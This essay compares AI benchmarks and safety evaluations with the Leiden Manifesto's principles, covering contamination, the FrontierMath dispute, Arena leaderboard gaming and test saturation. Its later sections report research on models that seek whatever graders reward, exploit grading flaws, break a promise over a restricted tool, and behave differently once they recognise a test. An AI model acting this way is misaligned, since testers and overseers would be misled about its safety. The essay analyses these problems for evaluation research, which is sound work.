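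The experts used as a baseline must also come from the field being tested. A chemist's score on a biology test is a poor baseline for biology, much as psychology was a poor one for the historians. The manifesto recommends that each field choose its own indicators from a suite, which may suit AI even better than research. Nurses or tax lawyers who pick a test for a model usually have less of a stake in the result than historians who pick their own indicators, though they may worry about their jobs.

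METR's time horizon is itself a human baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put tasks from different collections on one scale according to how long they take people. This helps, but an hour of one kind of human work is not equivalent to an hour of another for a model. When METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

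### Why danger needs a fixed limit

Adjusting for field makes rankings fairer because it removes differences that nobody should get credit or blame for, such as the low citation counts in mathematics. But if a model's safeguards are weaker in Kiswahili, an evaluator wants to find that weakness, and grading the model against what is normal for Kiswahili would hide it. An evaluator should correct for a bad translation or an unreliable judge, and leave the rest of the difference in the score.

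Percentiles cause two further problems for safety claims. First, they limit the influence of extreme cases. That is useful in bibliometrics, where it stops one extraordinary paper from dominating the result, but in safety the extreme case may be most of the risk. Second, a percentile stays the same when all the models get worse together. If five models comply with 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of dangerous requests one year, and with ten times those rates the next, the middle model keeps the same percentile even though its compliance has risen from 3% to 30%.

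Capability thresholds are absolute for this reason. OpenAI didn't need to compare its unreleased Astra model with anyone else's to act on one. On August 7, 2026, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%.

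Human baselines are still useful in safety for measuring how much difference a model makes, but the evaluator should subtract the baseline instead of dividing by it. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out one kind of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and another kind from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The first increase is tenfold and the second is a hundredfold. But if a million people tried each attack, the model would add 9,000 successes of the first kind and only 99 of the second. If the two attacks do equal damage, the first is far more dangerous.

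A new model can add little risk if an equally dangerous one is already on the market, so a developer might still argue for a relative standard. But if every developer reasons this way, each can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and the danger can grow without limit even though no single release adds much. A fixed threshold prevents this, provided developers don't move it.

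## Can evaluation be open, and can the evaluated check it?

A fixed limit on danger depends on accurate measurement, so people outside the company need some way to check the measurements. The Leiden Manifesto's fourth principle is to keep methods open, transparent and simple, and its fifth is to let those evaluated verify the data. In bibliometrics, both require little beyond accurate record-keeping. Suppose a university publishes its method and data, and a researcher notices that the database has missed 3 of her 40 papers. She can report the error and make the count more accurate without disadvantaging anyone. Seeing the data doesn't let her change the papers she has already published.

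An AI test can stop working once people have seen it, because its questions may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Some tests of dangerous abilities also contain information that would help an attacker.

### How much leaked questions raise a score

Leaks from public tests are easy to find. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks in that coding benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of the task descriptions or of the original programmers' fixes. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID.

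OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, though the model may have solved some without remembering anything. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark leaks now affect base models too, which have been through only the first stage of training. Some of these models reproduce complete benchmark questions with their reference answers.

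Finding a leak doesn't show how much it raised the score, so researchers have leaked questions on purpose to measure the effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%. A few thousand leaked questions therefore raised the average by more than half as much as 80 times more ordinary data did.

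*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect more cleanly. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two copies on the same task. Models that hadn't seen the fact were right about 25% of the time, which is what guessing would give. Training on the fact raised that by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Rewording the questions hardly reduced the gain, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh changed the structure of the task.

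Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found the opposite about rewording. They trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies pushed them close to the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the whole advantage disappeared.

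The difference probably comes from what the models had to remember. Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions word for word, while Singh's needed only one short fact, which was just as useful in a reworded question. If so, rewording a test will catch memorised wording but may miss memorised facts. Neither experiment gives a correction for a frontier model's score. Schaeffer's largest model had 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

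### Rankings survive leaks better than scores do

If every model has seen the same questions, all their scores rise, but their ranking may not change. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared how 47 public models ranked on 3,691 original questions and on reworded versions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect cheating, because a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on one of the tests fell 17 places when that test's questions were reworded. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when leaks gave half of the models about 16 extra points on half of the questions.

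This is good evidence about older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. It also relies on rewording, although the correlation was still 0.972 when Xiao and Cheng used newly written questions. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) is less reassuring about recent models. It compared the answers of 22 frontier models with published measurements of molecules, digit by digit, and found that many models were reproducing the measurements from memory in 5 of 12 datasets, mostly popular ones. Disguising the molecules changed the models' ranking, though some of that change may have come from the disguise altering the task.

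A buyer can put some trust in a ranking from a test whose questions have leaked, especially where the gaps between models are large, but leaks distort the absolute scores that safety claims depend on.

Models that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking it, even if they never saw the test in training. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on medical questions. On one older benchmark, the main agent came across the published answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. The paper says that such leaks can raise scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 difficult biology and chemistry questions. That matches the gap between the agent's overall score on that set (24.8%) and its score on the questions where its searches turned up no pages linked to a benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found the answer to only three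 of the 149 questions, which can add at most two points. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

### Tests that are dangerous to publish

A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen needs an answer key, and a good one is a set of correct instructions. Publishing only the questions may be less harmful, but they can still show which steps experts consider difficult. Records of successful attacks pose a similar problem. Gray Swan's November contest produced about 160,000. Publishing them all would let other researchers check how Gray Swan had judged them, but it would also give criminals a large collection of attacks to try.

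Leaks make a model look too dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge, but too safe on a test of its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses only 90% of dangerous requests overall, but refuses all 500 prompts in a public test because its developer trained it on them. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate would appear to be below 0.6%, when it is really 10%. Openness is therefore most harmful for tests of safeguards, where mistakes also do the most damage.

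### Who are "the evaluated"?

A researcher who checks her own record knows which papers are hers and suffers if the record is wrong. When an AI developer checks an evaluation of its own model, the public bears much of the risk if the result is too favourable.

Developers can still be very good at checking evaluations. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended another public benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. These audits were possible only because the tasks were public, and they helped everyone who uses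 the benchmarks. The fifth principle is meant to allow this kind of correction, and public debate similarly led the Leiden centre to correct its indicator in 2010.

But a developer has more reason to look for mistakes that lower its score than for mistakes that raise it. Researchers have the same incentive, and are more likely to report a missing paper than one the database has wrongly credited to them. OpenAI's first audit looked only at tasks its model had trouble with, so it was bound to find mainly tests that were too strict. The second audit was better balanced. In 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' main complaint was that the tests would pass an incomplete solution, a fault that makes models look better.

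The fifth principle also covers only half of what AI evaluation requires. It lets the evaluated see the evaluator's data, but an evaluator would also have to see the developer's training data to know whether the model was trained on the test. Developers rarely show that data to anyone, so their claims not to have trained on a test are very hard to check.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Such a promise was at the centre of a dispute in January 2025. Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models scored below 2%. A month later OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which Fortune (2025) reported scored just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

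An Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but said there was a verbal agreement not to use them for training. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But he said that "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

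Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and it would have all the solutions except those to a set of 50. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's role. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

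None of these accounts gives evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can get an inflated score without training on the test. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 25% on 300 problems, and releases whichever scores highest. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be nearly 4 points too high. The real effect is smaller because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems, but a promise not to train on the test wouldn't prevent it.

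The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that even the 50 held-back problems were not really secret, since OpenAI would own the questions and lack only the solutions. His objection is fair, because a company could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. But that would be expensive and hard to explain if it became public, so holding back the solutions still helps.

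Epoch has since used the held-back problems as a check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro, with Tier 4 the hardest:

| | Problems | Solutions OpenAI has | Score on those | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems for which OpenAI has the solutions. It did 10 points better on them in Tiers 1–3 but much worse in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-back problems, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 15 points either way, so the real advantage could be anything from about −5 to 25 points. A check of this size would show whether a model had memorised most of the solutions, but a modest advantage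 could easily go undetected.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch now states its conflict of interest on the benchmark's pages. In *Funders*, Epoch AI promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. This restores part of the fourth principle, because readers who can't see the benchmark problems can still find out who else has seen them.

The problems had more errors than Epoch AI first thought. After a second review of a random sample, it estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

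Secrecy probably helped these errors last, because few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could look for them. Errors can also last in public tests. SWE-bench Verified had been public for a year and a half when OpenAI reported that so many of its tasks were faulty. But outsiders willing to do the work can correct a public test without relying on its owner, as they must with a secret one.

Epoch's newest benchmark avoids much of the difficulty by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Epoch can publish the problems because there are no answers to leak, and it retires each problem once someone solves it. Epoch is the benchmark's sole owner and sells access to the verifiers to anyone, though OpenAI was the only buyer at the July 2026 launch. A company with a verifier can test many more answers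 than rivals without one, but an answer it finds that way is usually still a real discovery.

The benchmark covers a narrow range of problems because a computer has to be able to check the answers, which rules out many important questions. Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution. The benchmark also doesn't report percentage scores, so it is less convenient for ranking models.

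### When comment becomes veto

An outside evaluator has good reasons to show its findings to the developer before publishing them. The developer may notice that the evaluator used the wrong settings, or that the report would reveal an unfixed security flaw. This kind of review is a reasonable version of the fifth principle, which lets the researchers being evaluated verify the data but gives them no power to stop the evaluation.

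A developer's right to comment on an evaluation becomes a veto when the evaluator can't publish without the developer's agreement. OpenAI had a veto over disclosing who funded FrontierMath, and even the delay mattered, because people discussed the benchmark for over a month without knowing. METR, by contrast, had kept the right to say where Anthropic's redactions affected its findings.

A better contract would give the developer until a fixed date to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of a few agreed kinds of secret. The evaluator would then publish, note what it had removed, and print the developer's reply next to its own conclusions. No contract for a single evaluation can prevent the developer from refusing to cooperate next time.

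### Partial remedies

Evaluators have several ways to keep some openness without spoiling the test. This comparison is an analysis of what each leaves of the two principles:

| Remedy | What stays open | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Open method, secret questions | Rules, instructions and scoring | The settings, but not the answer key |
| New questions on a schedule | The method, and usually the old questions | Earlier rounds |
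| Publication after retirement | Everything, but late | Everything, but late |
| Trusted third party | The third party's conclusions | Little directly; the third party checks for it |
| Reporting checklist | Facts about the test | Whether those facts are right, if it has the data |

FrontierMath has an open method but secret questions. Epoch publishes the instructions it gives each model, the limits on how much the model may write, and a few sample problems. The scoring is simple, as the manifesto recommends, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, similarly keeps its test private and releases only examples. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that private tests give too much authority to whoever runs them. The errors in FrontierMath support that warning. The questions also become less secret with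 use, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there.

Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from any one leak. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does this by measuring how well models predict newly published text. Nobody has to write questions or keep them secret, so the test can still largely follow both principles, but it is meant for comparing base models and provides little evidence about whether a finished product is safe. When evaluators replace ordinary questions, scores from different rounds are hard to compare. If a model's true rate is 80% on two fresh sets of 400 questions, its two scores can differ by more than 5 points through luck alone, even if the sets are equally hard. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running older models on the new questions or replacing only some of the questions each time.

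Publishing a test after its retirement lets outsiders check everything, as long as they can be sure it is the same test. Wohnig and colleagues propose using a hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The evaluator publishes the hash before the test and the questions afterwards. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the evaluator did not swap questions after the scores came in. This follows the manifesto's principle that rules should be set before the work is complete. The method suits rankings, where a delay of a few months does little harm, better than safety claims, where the public may already be using the model when someone discovers that the test was faulty. Some safety tests are also too dangerous ever to publish.

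For those tests, a trusted third party is probably the best substitute. The manifesto accepts "third-party audit" as an alternative to researchers verifying their own data. A government institute could examine a pathogen test's answer key without showing it to the public or the developer. It could also search the developer's training data for the test questions without showing that data to the evaluator. This allows verification but not openness, since everyone else has to trust the institute.

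Checklists require facts about a test rather than the test itself. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, drawn partly from interviews with more than 20 people who make, use or regulate AI. At least two team members rated each benchmark, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. Most benchmark developers did not report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to reproduce. The team also invites corrections on its website, which gives benchmark developers the right that the fifth principle gives to researchers.

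BetterBench only partly avoids the conflict between openness and secrecy. It gives credit for making test data accessible and for measures against contamination, such as encrypting the questions or marking them with a unique code so that developers can filter them out of training data. A benchmark that never releases its questions would lose points for accessibility, even if withholding them is the safest choice.

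A checklist for biological-risk tests would therefore need to give credit for different information, which a developer could report without publishing any questions: how many questions there were, who wrote them, how experts scored, how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were on. OpenAI disclosed some of this about the exploratory biology test in its GPT-6.2 system card, but readers couldn't check whether the test's 21 answers were right. FrontierMath had a published description of its peer review and an estimated error rate, but two fifths of its problems needed correcting or deleting.

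## What happens when scores become targets, and how soon must they be replaced?

Correcting a test's errors doesn't stop people from aiming at its score. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure loses its value as a measure once people aim at it. The Leiden Manifesto says evaluators should expect indicators to change behaviour (principle 9) and should regularly review and update them (principle 10).

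Making a measure a target distorts it when people can raise the measure without improving what it stands for. Suppose researchers' citation counts depend partly on the quality of their work and partly on how often they cite themselves. If everyone self-cites at about the same rate, the counts still rank researchers by quality. Once a university pays for citations, those most willing to cite themselves move up, and the ranking partly reflects that willingness.

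### What happened to 120 million papers

Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, looked for such effects in the records of more than 120 million papers. They found large changes in how researchers publish:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of authors per paper | 1.41 (1900) | 4.51 (2014) |
| Average length of a paper, in pages | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 (2014) |
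| Share of papers that cite an author's own earlier work | 3.67% (1950) | 8.29% (2014) |
| Papers in the first ten years of a career | 1.55 (careers begun in 1950) | 4.05 (begun in 2000) |

These trends fit Goodhart's law, since researchers can publish more papers by making them shorter and sharing the authorship, but they also fit other explanations. Big experiments need big teams, and a paper with more authors is more likely to cite earlier work by one of them even if nobody is trying to raise a citation count. The timing also fits Goodhart's law poorly. Papers lost about 0.11 pages a year between 1950 and 1990, but only 0.07 a year from then to 2014, when citation databases went online and the h-index appeared.

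Fire and Guestrin cite better evidence, a survey of researchers by Fong and Wilhite that drew more than 12,000 responses and found widespread misattribution in papers and grant proposals. Most respondents disapproved of such manipulation, but many felt pressured to take part. The survey can't show how common the practice is, because Fong and Wilhite approached more than 110,000 people and most didn't respond. It does show researchers changing their behaviour because of the numbers, which neither the trend in page lengths nor Australia's payment per paper establishes.

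AI scores can diverge from what they are meant to measure because developers tune their models for a leaderboard, because training teaches a model to produce whatever its grader scores highly, or because a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

### Picking the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million contests, involving 243 models, on Arena, the site where visitors vote between two unnamed models. It found that developers could game Arena even though its questions are always new, because the site let them test several unreleased versions of a model in private and then publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

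The highest of 27 scores is partly due to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operators, then called LMArena, replied that the gap was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer that picks the highest score benefits from this kind of error.

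The two copies' scores had margins of about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11. With that error, the highest of 27 identical copies would on average score 22 points too high, which could move it past several rivals in a crowded ranking. But 22 points is a small difference in quality, since it predicts that voters will prefer the model 53% of the time when the true figure is 50%.

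LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from picking the best version at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. This is plausible. With 3,000 votes per version, a rough calculation gives a standard error of 6 points and a gain of 14 from picking the best of 50. LMArena was also right to reject a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, because the simulation's results depended on how much the versions were assumed to differ. The study's summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the text gives about 50 points from 20.

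New votes correct for luck but not for tuning. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, a gap of slightly more than twice its standard error. If that gap is real, new votes will confirm it. The Decoder reports that LMArena said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That would be true if people voted only for what is good for them, but Prolific found that people slightly favour flattery, so a developer that chooses among 27 versions by people's votes will tend to choose a more flattering one.

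Developers can also train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result reveals little about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate with Arena's at 98.6%, but that doesn't answer the objection, because two measures can agree closely until a developer trains for one of them.

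Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, limit the number of private versions, retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose models for contests more fairly, and list the models it had retired. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. Arena's first reply disappointed Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. It stressed that Arena publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, which doesn't help if the developer chose that model for its score.

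Arena has changed some of its rules. As of April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* provides for a public list of retired models and marks a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous testing, until enough people have voted after the release. But developers may still test many versions without disclosing all the scores. The new rules reduce the effect of luck fairly well but don't address tuning.

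### Competition doesn't always spoil a ranking

ImageNet is the best counterexample to a strict reading of Goodhart's law. Developers competed on it for nearly a decade, yet its ranking of models still held on other datasets. Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that more than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark whose test images anyone could download.

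One likely reason is that everyone had the same opportunity, so tuning could raise all the scores without changing the order. At Arena the opportunities were unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. LMArena says that any developer may enter as many versions as LMArena's system can handle. But equal opportunity helps only with ranking, and does not make the public safer when every developer tunes its model to refuse the dangerous requests in a public test.

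A target can also change the models themselves without making the score wrong. Epoch AI looked for faster progress in AI and found it in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that developers had explicitly targeted. The gains are real, but it would be a mistake to read them as general progress.

### Training a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another AI, scores a model's attempts. The model can learn to do the job well or to work out what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that nobody can tell these apart by watching the model while the grader rewards the right behaviour.

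Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what the model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on invented textbooks, papers and news articles. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the opposite. Both copies then wrote code.

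The grader gap is how often the copy that thinks graders like list comprehensions uses them, minus how often the other copy does. If the first uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership instead would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. The measure compares two opposing copies because a single copy might use more list comprehensions simply from exposure to so much text about them.

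Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from one training run and found that the gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed small when neither of the conflicting authorities was the grader, such as when users conflicted with leadership, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but couldn't finish the job without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finished work. This belief affected the early version much less.

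They also tried the measure on models whose behavior they already knew. When another team trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its grading, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points. This makes the method fairly convincing. But the versions of o3 had not yet undergone safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the study can't show how strongly today's public models seek reward.

Reward-seeking is a bigger problem for safety tests than contamination. A leaked question raises the score on one test, but a model that looks for whatever the grader rewards could do well on every test of good behaviour and behave differently when it finds no sign of grading. Training such a model to behave better may only teach it more about what graders reward.

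The grader gap could become a target. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked on the forum LessWrong whether the measure works partly because nobody yet uses it in training. The worry is sensible because a developer that trained its models to reduce the gap could shrink it without making them seek reward any less. The measure is therefore safer for checking the results of training than for training models.

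*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some habits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. This could happen because more tasks leave fewer rounds for each one. If a developer divides 1,000 rounds of training evenly among 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one of them can earn reward 100 times. With 500 tasks, it can earn reward only twice. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 1,000 rounds either way.

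This complicates the manifesto's advice to use a suite of indicators. Variety makes narrow tricks less rewarding, but in training it may also make a general strategy of pleasing graders relatively more rewarding. Honest work also succeeds across tasks, so the outcome probably depends on how often graders reward something other than honest work.

### When a model recognises the test

Recent measurements suggest that models increasingly notice when someone is testing or grading them. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Højmark and colleagues cite two findings by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found awareness of the grader in about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its surroundings could be exploited for reward, which can affect its behavior.

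These measurements don't give a rate of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's concern training and graders, which is slightly different from recognising a test. A monitor can also miss cases or raise false alarms, and one that reads only a model's written reasoning can't detect anything the model doesn't write down.

When a model recognises a test, its safety score becomes misleading only if it also changes its behaviour, but the error can then be large. Suppose model A misbehaves in 2% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.2% of tests. Model B misbehaves in 1% of jobs and never recognises a test, so testers will see it misbehave in 1% of tests. A will appear to misbehave one-fifth as often as B, when it actually misbehaves twice as often in real jobs. Rankings of ordinary ability suffer less, because a model that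 tries harder during a test still demonstrates something it can do.

### Don't scholars know they are being assessed?

One could argue that evaluation awareness is nothing new, because researchers always know that someone will assess them, and the comparison partly holds. A doctoral student whose supervisor presses for early publication learns what reviewers reward, much as a model learns what its grader rewards. The student may come to care about good work or only about acceptance, and the published papers may look the same either way.

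But the panel reads the same paper that other scientists rely on, even if its author wrote it with the panel in mind. Citations also come from other researchers' ordinary use of the work. A model's answers during a test, however, are separate from its answers to customers, so the two can differ. Teaching is a closer parallel, because a lecturer may prepare unusually well for the one class that an inspector attends.

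Fraud is a harder case for this argument, because a scientist who invents data also shows reviewers something better than the real work. But the false article stays public, and other scientists can try to repeat the experiment and fail. When a model behaves badly only in ordinary use, the behavior may go undetected unless somebody keeps the records and looks through them.

The ninth principle therefore applies very well to tuning a model for a leaderboard and reasonably well to a model giving answers that please its grader. It helps little when a model behaves differently during tests, because the manifesto is about evaluating published work, which doesn't change depending on who reads it.

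### How quickly tests wear out

The manifesto's tenth principle has a slow timetable behind it. Australia replaced its funding formula after about 15 years, and the Journal Citation Reports had been appearing for nearly 50 years when Clarivate cut the impact factor's decimals. AI benchmarks wear out much faster:

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.9% in 2020 | 86.4% in 2023, and 88% to 93% for leading models since 2024 |
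| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% in early 2025 | 44.7% by April 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| UK institute's simulated networks | a model first beat a small, weakly defended one in April 2026 | two models had beaten the hardest one by December 2026 |

The figures for MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the leading models. MMLU reached that point well below 100%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating.

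*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4 that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Epoch corrected the problems in June, so the early and late scores are not quite on the same test. If a third of Tier 4 had fatal errors before then, as Epoch's review suggested for the benchmark as a whole, even a perfect model couldn't have scored much above two thirds. The corrections might therefore explain some of the rise since the spring, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems, but they can't explain most of it.

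The UK AI Security Institute's results changed just as abruptly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models beat the institute's hardest network in every completed run, under the generous conditions the institute had set. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per break-in was $168.

A saturated test can't rank models, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between several that all score 97%. A saturated test of a dangerous ability is still useful, because if a model always breaks into the network, its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability. But the institute can't use the test to measure how much more capable the next model is.

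### METR's successive task suites

METR's experience shows that a replacement test suite can near saturation within weeks. The tasks behind its first time horizons, published in March 2025, mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). At the end of January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Five weeks later, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated.

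When models saturate METR's tasks, the time horizon estimate becomes imprecise, rather than settling at a maximum as an MMLU score does. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few that the interval around its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

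Analytical choices also matter more at this stage. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues moved to a new set of tasks. Newsroom America describes some as far longer than the old ones and others as more open-ended.

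### What a new test costs

Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to time people doing them. It pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, by Lee's calculation. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each. That comes to 3,200 hours, which the essay says could easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate, those hours would cost $160,000, so reaching a million would take pay of over $300 an hour or a lot of other expenses.

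The cost also grows as models improve. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a task at the limit of the best model's ability will take a person about 270 hours next year, up from 27 now. At $50 an hour, timing one person on it would cost $13,500 and take nearly seven weeks of full-time work, during which the horizon would grow by another third.

Evaluators also lose comparability when they change a test. METR's horizons for GPT-5 and an early version of GPT-4 show how much:

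| Tasks used | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite for both | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26 |
| New suite for both | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |
| Old for GPT-4, new for GPT-5 | 5.4 minutes | 214 minutes | 40 |

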